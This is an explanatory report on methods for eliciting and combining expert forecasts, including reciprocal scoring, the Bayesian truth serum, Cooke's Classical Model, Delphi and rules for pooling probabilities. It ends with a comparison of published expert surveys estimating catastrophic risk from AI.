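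The forecasts that assumed no policy change can be compared with events, and they were much too low. For 2020, the combined median was 280,000 deaths and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September. The study had no comparison group scored on outcomes, so it can't show whether reciprocal scoring contributed to these errors. But it shows that two skilled teams can agree closely on the effects of policies while badly underestimating the epidemic those policies are meant to control. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

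Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. That is a small distortion, but more than a third of a carefully chosen group had seen a reason to misreport their beliefs and had done so.

### Peer-based proxy scores

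A simpler method leaves the question unchanged. Experts forecast the event itself, and the organisers score them against a proxy for the outcome, such as the average forecast of their peers. If an expert reports q and expects the peers' average to be m, the expected squared distance is:

(q − m)² + variance of the peers' average

The expert cannot affect the variance, so the best report is m. Reporting m is honest only if m is also the expert's own belief, which means the expert thinks the peers' average is unbiased. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. The main difference is that its question is openly about other people's forecasts, while a proxy score rewards predicting those forecasts even though the question is about the event.

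Proxy scores are useful even for questions that resolve soon, because a single outcome is a noisy test of skill. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. Under the Brier score, the worse forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. If the forecasts are instead scored by their squared distance from a peer average of 32%, the better forecaster's penalty is 0.0004 and the other's is 0.0324, whatever the outcome. Proxy scores could therefore identify capable forecasters sooner. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones by outcomes, and the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to do it.

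Proxy scores could also identify the wrong people. If the peers' average were 55% instead of 32%, the forecaster who said 50% would look far better than the one who was right. An organiser can guard against this by including questions that will be settled soon and checking whether the people with good proxy scores also forecast those questions well.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed another method in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. The respondent's own answer then earns:

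ln(actual share giving that answer / typical predicted share)

The typical predicted share of an answer is the geometric mean of the respondents' predictions, which for n respondents is the nth root of their product. An answer earns a positive score if its actual share is higher than this mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose 100 specialists say whether they think a certain catastrophe is more than 5% likely by 2100. Forty say yes and predict that 35% of the group will say yes. The other 60 say no and predict that 20% will say yes.

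| Answer | Actual share | Typical predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | 0.47 |
| No | 60% | 74% | −0.20 |

The minority answer earns more because it was more common than the group predicted. The specialists could not have known this when they answered, but they still had a reason to be honest. People reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than people who don't share it do. A specialist who believes yes expects 35% of the group to agree. If that is right, the typical prediction of that share would be about 24%, and saying yes would earn about 0.36, compared with −0.13 for saying no. A specialist who believes no expects to earn about 0.04 for saying no and −0.11 for saying yes.

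The proof assumes that respondents with the same opinion would make the same predictions, and that each expects the others to be honest. The method works best with many respondents, because one person's answer then barely changes the share giving each answer. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But the formula is difficult to explain, and a specialist who doesn't follow it has to trust the organiser's claim that honesty is rewarded.

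The truth serum rewards people for reporting their opinion sincerely, whether or not it is right, so it gives them little reason to research the question. Reciprocal scoring does give them a reason to do the research, but it may lead them to hide an unusual conclusion that the truth serum would give them a reason to reveal.

### When the consensus is wrong

The main objection to reciprocal and proxy scoring is that they reward people for predicting a consensus even when it is wrong. In the Covid-19 study, for example, a forecaster who privately expected 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have been far closer to the truth than the combined median of 110,000, but would probably have earned more by reporting a number near that median.

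Defenders of the methods can reply that a forecaster with good evidence should expect other skilled people to find it and be persuaded by it. A forecaster who can't imagine a capable team reaching the same conclusion has some reason to doubt that conclusion. Also, the realistic alternative for a question about 2100 is to offer no incentive, and people without an incentive did worse in the 2021 experiment.

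This reply is persuasive when the evidence is public and people who study it tend to agree, but much weaker when they still disagree after studying the same evidence, as they do about catastrophe from AI. A forecaster can then predict the other team's median from its members' known views, without researching the question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say that the logic fails if forecasters can do this, and that each team's starting views must be unknown to the other. That is hard to arrange once earlier panels have published their medians. For example, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, and participants in a similar exercise today can look up its superforecasters' forecasts.

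Prelec's method offers a partial remedy. He and his colleagues later proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, rather than the most popular one. If most people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, those who know it is Canberra will usually also know that most people get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict few votes for Canberra, and it receives more than predicted. But this works because some people know the answer and understand why others don't, and nobody is in that position on questions about 2100.

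Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call predictions of other forecasters a "silver standard", to be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that can be checked. In one of their proposals, each team writes explanations that might change the other team's forecasts. On questions whose outcomes will become known, a team would earn credit only if its explanations made the other team's forecasts more accurate. A team that disagreed with the consensus and was right would then have a reason to argue its case.

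### The dispute over "rapid progress"

People who report predictions of a group's answers can also mistake them for probabilities of the event itself. The first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Under rapid progress, AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. Respondents estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

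A critic pointed out that this confused three questions:

- How probable is rapid progress?
- How probable is it that the panel will say progress was rapid?
- What percentage of panelists will say so?

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is:

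0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

More than two-fifths of that 36% comes from cases where the panel is wrong. Even if the expert thought the panel only 10% likely to be wrong in either direction, the answer would be 28%.

The survey's actual question was the third, about a percentage of people. If the expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% to do so otherwise, the best answer under the squared error that the panel used is the average, again 36%. Under absolute error, it would be the median, 20%, because progress probably won't be rapid. An expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress could therefore answer 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

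Inferring the experts' beliefs from their answers is also difficult. If they had all answered the third question exactly as the scoring rule rewards, and all shared these expectations of the panel, an average answer of 23% would imply an average belief in rapid progress of about 4%. If they instead expected 10% of panelists to be wrong whether or not progress was rapid, the same average answer would imply about 16%. Nobody asked the experts how reliable they thought the panel would be, so their average belief cannot be determined from their answers.

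Another critic showed how strange the question could seem by asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Most people would expect the answer to be close to either 0% or 100%, so an expert who thinks an eruption 51% likely might say 100%. Under squared error the best answer is 51%, which equals the probability of an eruption here because all the volcanologists would agree and be right. Expecting survey respondents to work this out is unrealistic, particularly after they have read several pages of scenarios. One superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the wrong question. The report's text and footnote also described two different questions, neither of which was the one in the survey. The published average probably mixes answers to all three.

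The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Members of the team defended asking the question this way because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel gives the institute something to score. Karger, who works on the panel, added that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, but that it is still useful to learn what they expect their peers to say. He also said that the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and the critic agreed that one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

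It makes sense to want something to score, but that doesn't make the answer a measure of belief. One expert may say 50% because rapid progress seems as likely as not and the panel seems reliable. Another may say 50% despite being almost certain that progress will be slow, because they expect the panelists to answer at random. The panel's later question about artificial general intelligence does ask for a probability, but since a majority vote of panelists will settle it, that is strictly the probability of a verdict.

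### Asking for the belief and the prediction separately

Organisers can avoid the confusion by asking two questions and scoring only the second:

1. "How probable do you think it is that AI progress by the end of 2030 will best match the rapid scenario?"
2. "How probable do you think it is that more panelists will choose 'rapid' than either of the other descriptions at the end of 2030?"

The answer to the first question is the expert's forecast, which earns nothing, so an expert with an unusual view loses no money by stating it. The second question has a checkable result, so the Brier score can reward an honest answer. The critic suggested also asking what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened, which would show how far the expert trusts the panel.

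For a question about 2100, the second question can ask for the other team's current median forecast, so the organisers can pay the prize within days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a similar pairing for long-range forecasts. They expect the prospect of quick feedback to make people more careful, though they had not yet tested whether the benefit lasts over long horizons. It is also uncertain whether researching the paid question improves people's answers to the unpaid one.

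It makes sense to ask for the expert's own belief before the expert starts thinking about the group. Some people will still give the same number twice to appear consistent, so the instructions should say that the two answers can differ. If an expert gives a catastrophe a 20% probability and predicts that the group's median will be 3%, the interviewer should ask what the other forecasters are missing. The expert may know of evidence the others haven't seen. If so, the organisers can circulate it and ask both teams again.

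## Testing experts, running the panel and combining its judgements

One simple way to run a panel is to circulate new evidence and ask everyone again. Organisers must also decide whom to recruit, how far to trust each member, when to let members talk to each other, and how to combine their judgements into one. Suppose a city below a volcano convenes five volcanologists to estimate what percentage of its roofs would collapse under the ash of a major eruption, and how likely such an eruption is within ten years.

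Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that age, experience and the opinion of peers rarely identify who will judge best. They suggest recruiting a varied group, because people who think differently are more likely to make errors that cancel out. Groups of 5 to 12 typically improve on individual judgements, and adding more people helps progressively less.

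### Choosing seed questions

The city can test its experts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer predictions on the panel's own subject that can be checked soon after the interviews. For example, a panel that meets in November to discuss childhood vaccination in 2030 could predict recent vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. If no such figures are due, unpublished data on the same subject are the next best choice. Past results from a related subject are a last resort, but they may be the only option when the problem is new. Researchers studying a parasite that had only recently appeared in one species of oyster had to ask seed questions about other combinations of parasite and oyster.

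The city could draw seed questions from an unpublished survey of roof damage from earlier eruptions. Questions about volcanic gases would be easier to find, but they would give the most influence to whoever knows most about gases. Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the panel's main questions, because in research they cite, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities were related.

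Hemming and colleagues advise against questions that experts can easily guess or that are so hard that no expert could form a reasonable judgement. A very hard question mainly tests whether an expert is willing to give a huge range. Questions chosen for their surprising answers inflate measured overconfidence.

The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. One or two specialists should help write the questions and try them out, but they cannot then join the panel. If the answers already exist, a facilitator should be present while the experts work.

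### Calibration as a p-value

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, the best-known method of turning answers to seed questions into weights. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 seed questions, about 1 true value should fall in a calibrated expert's lowest band, 9 in each of the middle bands and 1 in the highest.

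Suppose the truths for one expert instead fall 4, 6, 6 and 4. As shares of the 20 questions, these are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, compared with the expected 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. For M questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the test statistic is:

2M × the sum over the four bands of s ln(s/p)

For this expert it is:

2 × 20 × [2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 12.4

The statistic is zero when the observed and expected shares match, and it grows as they differ more. If the expert's quantiles were right and the questions were independent, it would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A value of 12.4 or more would then occur about 0.6% of the time, and this p-value, 0.006, is the expert's calibration score. The expert was clearly overprecise, since eight truths fell outside the 90% ranges when only two should have.

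The same calculation shows why easy seed questions mislead. Suppose the organisers replace ten of the 20 questions with easy ones, and the true values for these fall five in each of the two middle bands. If the expert does as badly as before on the other ten, with true values falling 2, 3, 3 and 2 across the four bands, the totals become 2, 8, 8 and 2. The calibration score rises from 0.006 to 0.62, although the expert is no better at judging anything uncertain.

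A p-value also depends on the number of questions. With ten hard questions and truths falling 2, 3, 3 and 2 in the four bands, the expert would score about 0.10 and pass the usual 5% test. Organisers should therefore compare calibration scores only between experts who faced the same number of questions. Even then, differences between high scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions but different medians for four of them. One expert got those four medians exactly right but scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, because the model counts a truth equal to the median as falling in the band below it.

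### The information score, the cutoff and the weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving wide ranges that reveal almost nothing, so the model scores informativeness separately. The organiser takes an interval that contains all the experts' values and, for a seed question, the truth, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. For a percentage, the interval can simply run from 0 to 100. If the expert's four bands take up shares r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ of this interval, the information score for that question is:

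0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The score is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval, and higher for one who concentrates it. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, despite the wide range, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The formula does not compare the quantiles with the truth, so an expert can get a high score even when the quantiles are completely wrong.

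The model multiplies the calibration score by the average information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their products. The city's five experts might have these results on 20 seed questions, with a cutoff of 0.05:

| Expert | Truths in the four bands | Calibration score | Average information score | Product | Weight |
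|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 42% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 53% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 5% |
| E | 1, 15, 3, 1 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0 |

B gets more weight than A because B is twice as informative and still well calibrated. C gives the most informative answers but is too often wrong. D's ranges are so wide that they always contain the true value, and E usually overestimates. Calibration affects the product more than information does because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel. Hanea and Nane found that the information scores of 322 experts ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81, a factor of about 15. An expert therefore cannot make up for very poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

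The organiser can let the software choose the cutoff instead of fixing it at 0.05. The software tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, combines the experts who meet it, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. It keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of calibration and information scores. Over many questions, a cutoff above zero also makes the weights work as a proper scoring rule, so experts maximise their expected weight by reporting the quantiles they believe.

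The model combines the experts' answers by averaging their probabilities. Suppose their distributions imply chances of 30%, 5%, 95%, 40% and 80% that more than 60% of the roofs would collapse. The weights in the table give a combined chance of about 17%, while equal weights would give 50%, mostly because of C and E. An official who relies on the lower figure is assuming that experts who did well on past roof damage will also do well on this city.

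Experts with no weight can still influence the result, because their values help set the interval used for scoring. In a study of ice sheets, removing one such expert entirely lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. The model can also use a separate information score for each question. An expert who is unfamiliar with a topic can then express doubt by giving a wide range, which reduces their influence on that answer, instead of refusing to answer.

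If an expert skips some seed questions, the usual software scores everyone as if they had answered only as many as that expert did. If D answered only ten of the 20, C's calibration score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.10, above the 0.05 cutoff, so one expert's skipped questions can let another pass who would otherwise fail.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Experts vary enough for weighting to be worth considering. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three-quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. But a combination chosen for its score on the seed questions will look good on them, so a fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

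Researchers can rarely check a panel's answers to the questions it was convened for, so they test weighting methods by dividing the seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set performance weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible way of choosing the 80%, which for ten questions means 45 ways of choosing eight. Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur less than once in a million times.

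Performance weights did better overall because they produced much narrower, and so more informative, distributions. Their average calibration score on the test questions across the 49 studies was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They therefore suit an official who can't act on a very wide range better than one who mainly wants to avoid being surprised. The results also varied greatly between studies. In Colson and Cooke's 33, the product of calibration and informativeness under performance weights ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 times the product under equal weights. The gains tended to be larger when the panel contained at least one very well-calibrated expert.

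Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they expanded their analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the two deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the forecaster who favours heads looks four times as good, and the combined forecast for heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the tail whose removal caused the shift.

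Another objection is that experts' scores may reflect luck or a lapse in concentration. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were only noise, real panels should look like shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others within a session. It does not test the most important assumption, that the experts who do best on questions with known answers also do best on questions without them.

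Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts improves the result, and they insisted in the title of their follow-up article that only experimental evidence can settle the matter. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title as their first article, objected that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance in their evaluation. Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the large favourable comparisons, so independent tests would be especially useful. Hemming and colleagues applied the model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that performance weights can help, but that nobody can guarantee it in advance.

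How organisers combine ranges may matter more than how they weight experts. Suppose two experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges as possibilities. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

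Across 570 such estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging the medians was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distribution's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions.

### When to let experts talk

In the standard version of the Classical Model, experts give their estimates separately and may discuss only what the questions mean. This keeps dominant personalities from influencing the numbers, but it also prevents experts from correcting each other's mistakes. Three other methods allow more exchange.

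The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, and the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and the reasons for them. The experts then revise their answers privately, and the process repeats for one or more rounds. The organisers normally take the median of the last round as the group's answer.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the question and give a private estimate, often by answering the four-step question about ranges. They then see the group's estimates and discuss the differences, in person or remotely, without having to agree. Each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these, usually with equal weights.

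In the Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts end by agreeing on a single probability distribution. They first write down their judgements privately, and a facilitator displays these as distributions. After a discussion, the facilitator asks the group to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing it. The experts do not have to give up their own opinions to do this.

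| Method | Private estimates | Discussion | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Model | Once | Before the estimates, to clarify the questions | Average weighted by performance on seed questions |
| Delphi | In every round | Anonymous comments between rounds | Usually the median of the last round |
| IDEA | Before and after discussion | Between the two estimates | Average of the second estimates |
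| Sheffield | Before discussion | After the private estimates, with a facilitator | A distribution agreed by the group |

There is some evidence that discussion improves accuracy. In the geopolitical tournament, teamwork raised untrained forecasters' accuracy by more than it raised their confidence.

Hemming and colleagues also report that discussion and feedback improved forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. In that study, 58 experts in eight groups predicted the results of 13 future measurements. All the groups used IDEA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

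Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, as the two teams that forecast Covid-19 deaths showed. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels with 698 experts and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts who tended to agree with their colleagues were better calibrated in panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse calibrated in panels that were not. Organisers can't use agreement to tell these panels apart unless they already know some of the answers.

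### How a confident speaker can move the group

Suppose the five volcanologists privately put the chance of a major eruption within ten years at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. If the discussion starts before they write these numbers down, the expert at 60% may announce firmly that the volcano will erupt. The others may take this for near-certainty, when that expert is just willing to give a firm answer at 60%.

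If each of the others moves a quarter of the way towards 60%, their forecasts become 16.5%, 18.75%, 22.5% and 30%. The mean rises from 19% to 30% and the median from 10% to 22.5%. Using the median does little to limit the speaker's influence because the speaker has changed everyone else's answer. The forecasts are also closer together, so an outsider may take the result more seriously, although nobody has produced new evidence.

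Collecting private estimates first records what people thought before the discussion. The facilitator can then ask for the reasons behind the highest and lowest numbers, starting with the quieter experts. When someone gives a firm verdict, the facilitator should ask for the probability behind it. Delphi also hides who said what, which reduces the influence of status, but a forcefully written comment can still sway the panel. The Sheffield framework needs an especially careful facilitator because the experts must agree on a final answer, and a stubborn expert can hold out until the others give way. IDEA lets experts reject the majority's view in private at the end, though the discussion may still have influenced them.

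### Combining five probabilities

The city still needs to combine the original private forecasts of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% into one figure. It should not simply reuse the weights from the questions about roofs, because those questions tested ranges for quantities, and Hanea and Nane warn against mixing them with questions about the probability of an event. That leaves a choice among rules that treat the experts equally.

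The mean is 19.4% and the median is 10%. A third method averages the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is 0.25 and 60% is 1.5. An ordinary average of the five odds gives a 28% probability of an eruption, but averaging the odds against an eruption gives 6%. To avoid this inconsistency, analysts multiply the five odds and take the fifth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. This gives odds of 0.135, or a probability of 11.9%, whether they start with the odds for or against an eruption.

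Organisers can also push an average towards 0 or 1, which is often called extremising. One way is to raise its odds to a power greater than 1. The mean of 19.4% has odds of 0.241, and raising these to the power 1.5 gives 0.118, or a probability of 10.6%. The same calculation would move a mean of 80.6% to 89.4%.

The rules respond very differently to a change in a single forecast:

| Rule | Original forecasts | If 60% becomes 95% | If 2% becomes 1 in a million |
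|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.4% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Median | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Average of log odds | 11.9% | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Mean pushed with a power of 1.5 | 10.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |

The mean makes sense when the city can't tell which expert is right and doesn't want to dismiss any of them. Its Brier score is always at least as good as the average of the experts' own scores, and here it is better by 0.045 whether or not the volcano erupts. But one high forecast has a large effect on the mean when the others are close to zero, so an expert who exaggerates can easily raise it.

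The median is safer if someone may have misunderstood the question, mistyped an answer or exaggerated to influence the result. But it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees. If the expert at 60% has new measurements that point to an eruption, the median leaves out most of what the city needs to know. The facilitator should find out why a forecast is unusual before choosing a rule that suppresses it.

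If one expert's answer changes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the average of the log odds shifts substantially, while the mean probability barely changes. Averaging log odds therefore suits small probabilities when all the experts have thought carefully about the order of magnitude, but it is risky when some have not. One careless answer of "1 in a million" cuts the city's estimate from 11.9% to 1.8%, and a single answer of zero reduces the combined probability to zero whatever the other experts say.

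Pushing the average toward 0% or 100% is justified when experts have different evidence. Suppose five experts start at 50% and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70%. Each expert's odds rise from 1 to 7/3. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69, and the probability is almost 99%. The mean is only 70%, because averaging doesn't add the experts' evidence together. If all five have instead read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% is right.

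Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, explain this difference mathematically. As more people with independent evidence are included, their average becomes better at separating true statements from false ones, but also increasingly underconfident. Averaging people who share the same evidence mainly removes random errors, and the result need not become underconfident. They describe two earlier data sets that fit this pattern. In one, where people probably relied on different knowledge, averaging up to 21 people's estimates made it much easier to identify true statements. In the other, where people had the same information, averaging up to 60 people's estimates improved calibration but did little to help separate true statements from false ones.

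For rare events, pushing the average away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose past records give the volcano a 5% chance of a major eruption in any decade, and five experts with independent evidence all raise this to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by (1/9)/(1/19), or about 2.1, so combining all five gives about 69%. Pushing the average of 10% away from 50% by raising its odds to the power of 1.5 would instead give 3.6%. Organisers who want to push an average should therefore move it away from the probability the experts started with. They should also choose the size of the push by testing it on past questions, because experts' evidence usually overlaps.

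The city should choose its rule for combining the five experts' forecasts before it sees them. Otherwise, an official who wants a reassuring answer can pick the median, 10%, while one who wants money for shelters can pick the mean, 19%.

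## Expert estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

The choice between a mean and a median also affects the best-known forecasts about AI. In the latest AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, the mean probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was about 18%, and the median was 10%. Headline figures vary far more between studies, from less than 0.1% to more than 20%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because the studies asked different people about different events.

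### Five studies and their questions

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on 172 questions covering AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and they used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts about the distant future. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the tournament's median among AI specialists, which was roughly 3%. The estimate a reader takes away could therefore differ by a factor of about eight, depending on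 which of these two reports they read.

The institute then brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed. The sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters and the concerned group entirely of specialists. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics put it at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%, and neither group moved far towards the other. Lohn reports that the concerned group gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. On a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics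 and 40% for the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The main risk question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no date, so nobody could score the answers. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When the survey team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

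The median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people favour round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents answering 10% or more grows by a few percentage points. In the earlier survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart had already found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

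The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists forecast the probability that AI would directly cause one, first assuming slow progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. Under slow progress, AI is no more than a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

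| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That is about right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high. Each figure assumes a particular pace of progress. If slow, moderate and rapid progress were equally likely, and the risk under moderate progress lay between the other two, the overall risk by 2100 would be between 4.7% and 7.3%.

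The experts' written reasons show that "caused by AI" is hard to define. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Those who attributed most of the total to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated war or disease as substantial risks in their own right. Two experts who agree on the chance of an engineered pandemic could therefore give different answers if an AI system helped design the virus and only one of them counts that as a catastrophe caused by AI.

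The fifth study used the Delphi method, in which experts revise private answers after seeing anonymous summaries. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the specialists completed every round. Experts rated only the types of risk they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The study did not score the answers against outcomes. The report lists many of the experts as authors.

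| Study | Event | Horizon | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), about 3% (AI specialists) |
| Sceptics and concerned forecasters | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 0.1% (sceptics), 25% (concerned) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
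| Longitudinal panel, ninth wave | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable intangible harm, from one type of risk | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest-rated risk; medians not reported |

### Why the Delphi study's "catastrophe" is a different event

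The Delphi study has the shortest horizon in the table and one of the highest estimates. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

The most obvious reason is that the two studies define catastrophe differently. The longitudinal panel's question was about the deaths of ten per cent of humanity, or more than 800 million people. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is about one eight-hundredth of that. An event can also qualify in the Delphi study without killing anyone, through financial losses or intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. A series of cyberattacks that cost banks $150 billion would therefore be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but would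 not count towards the longitudinal panel's question.

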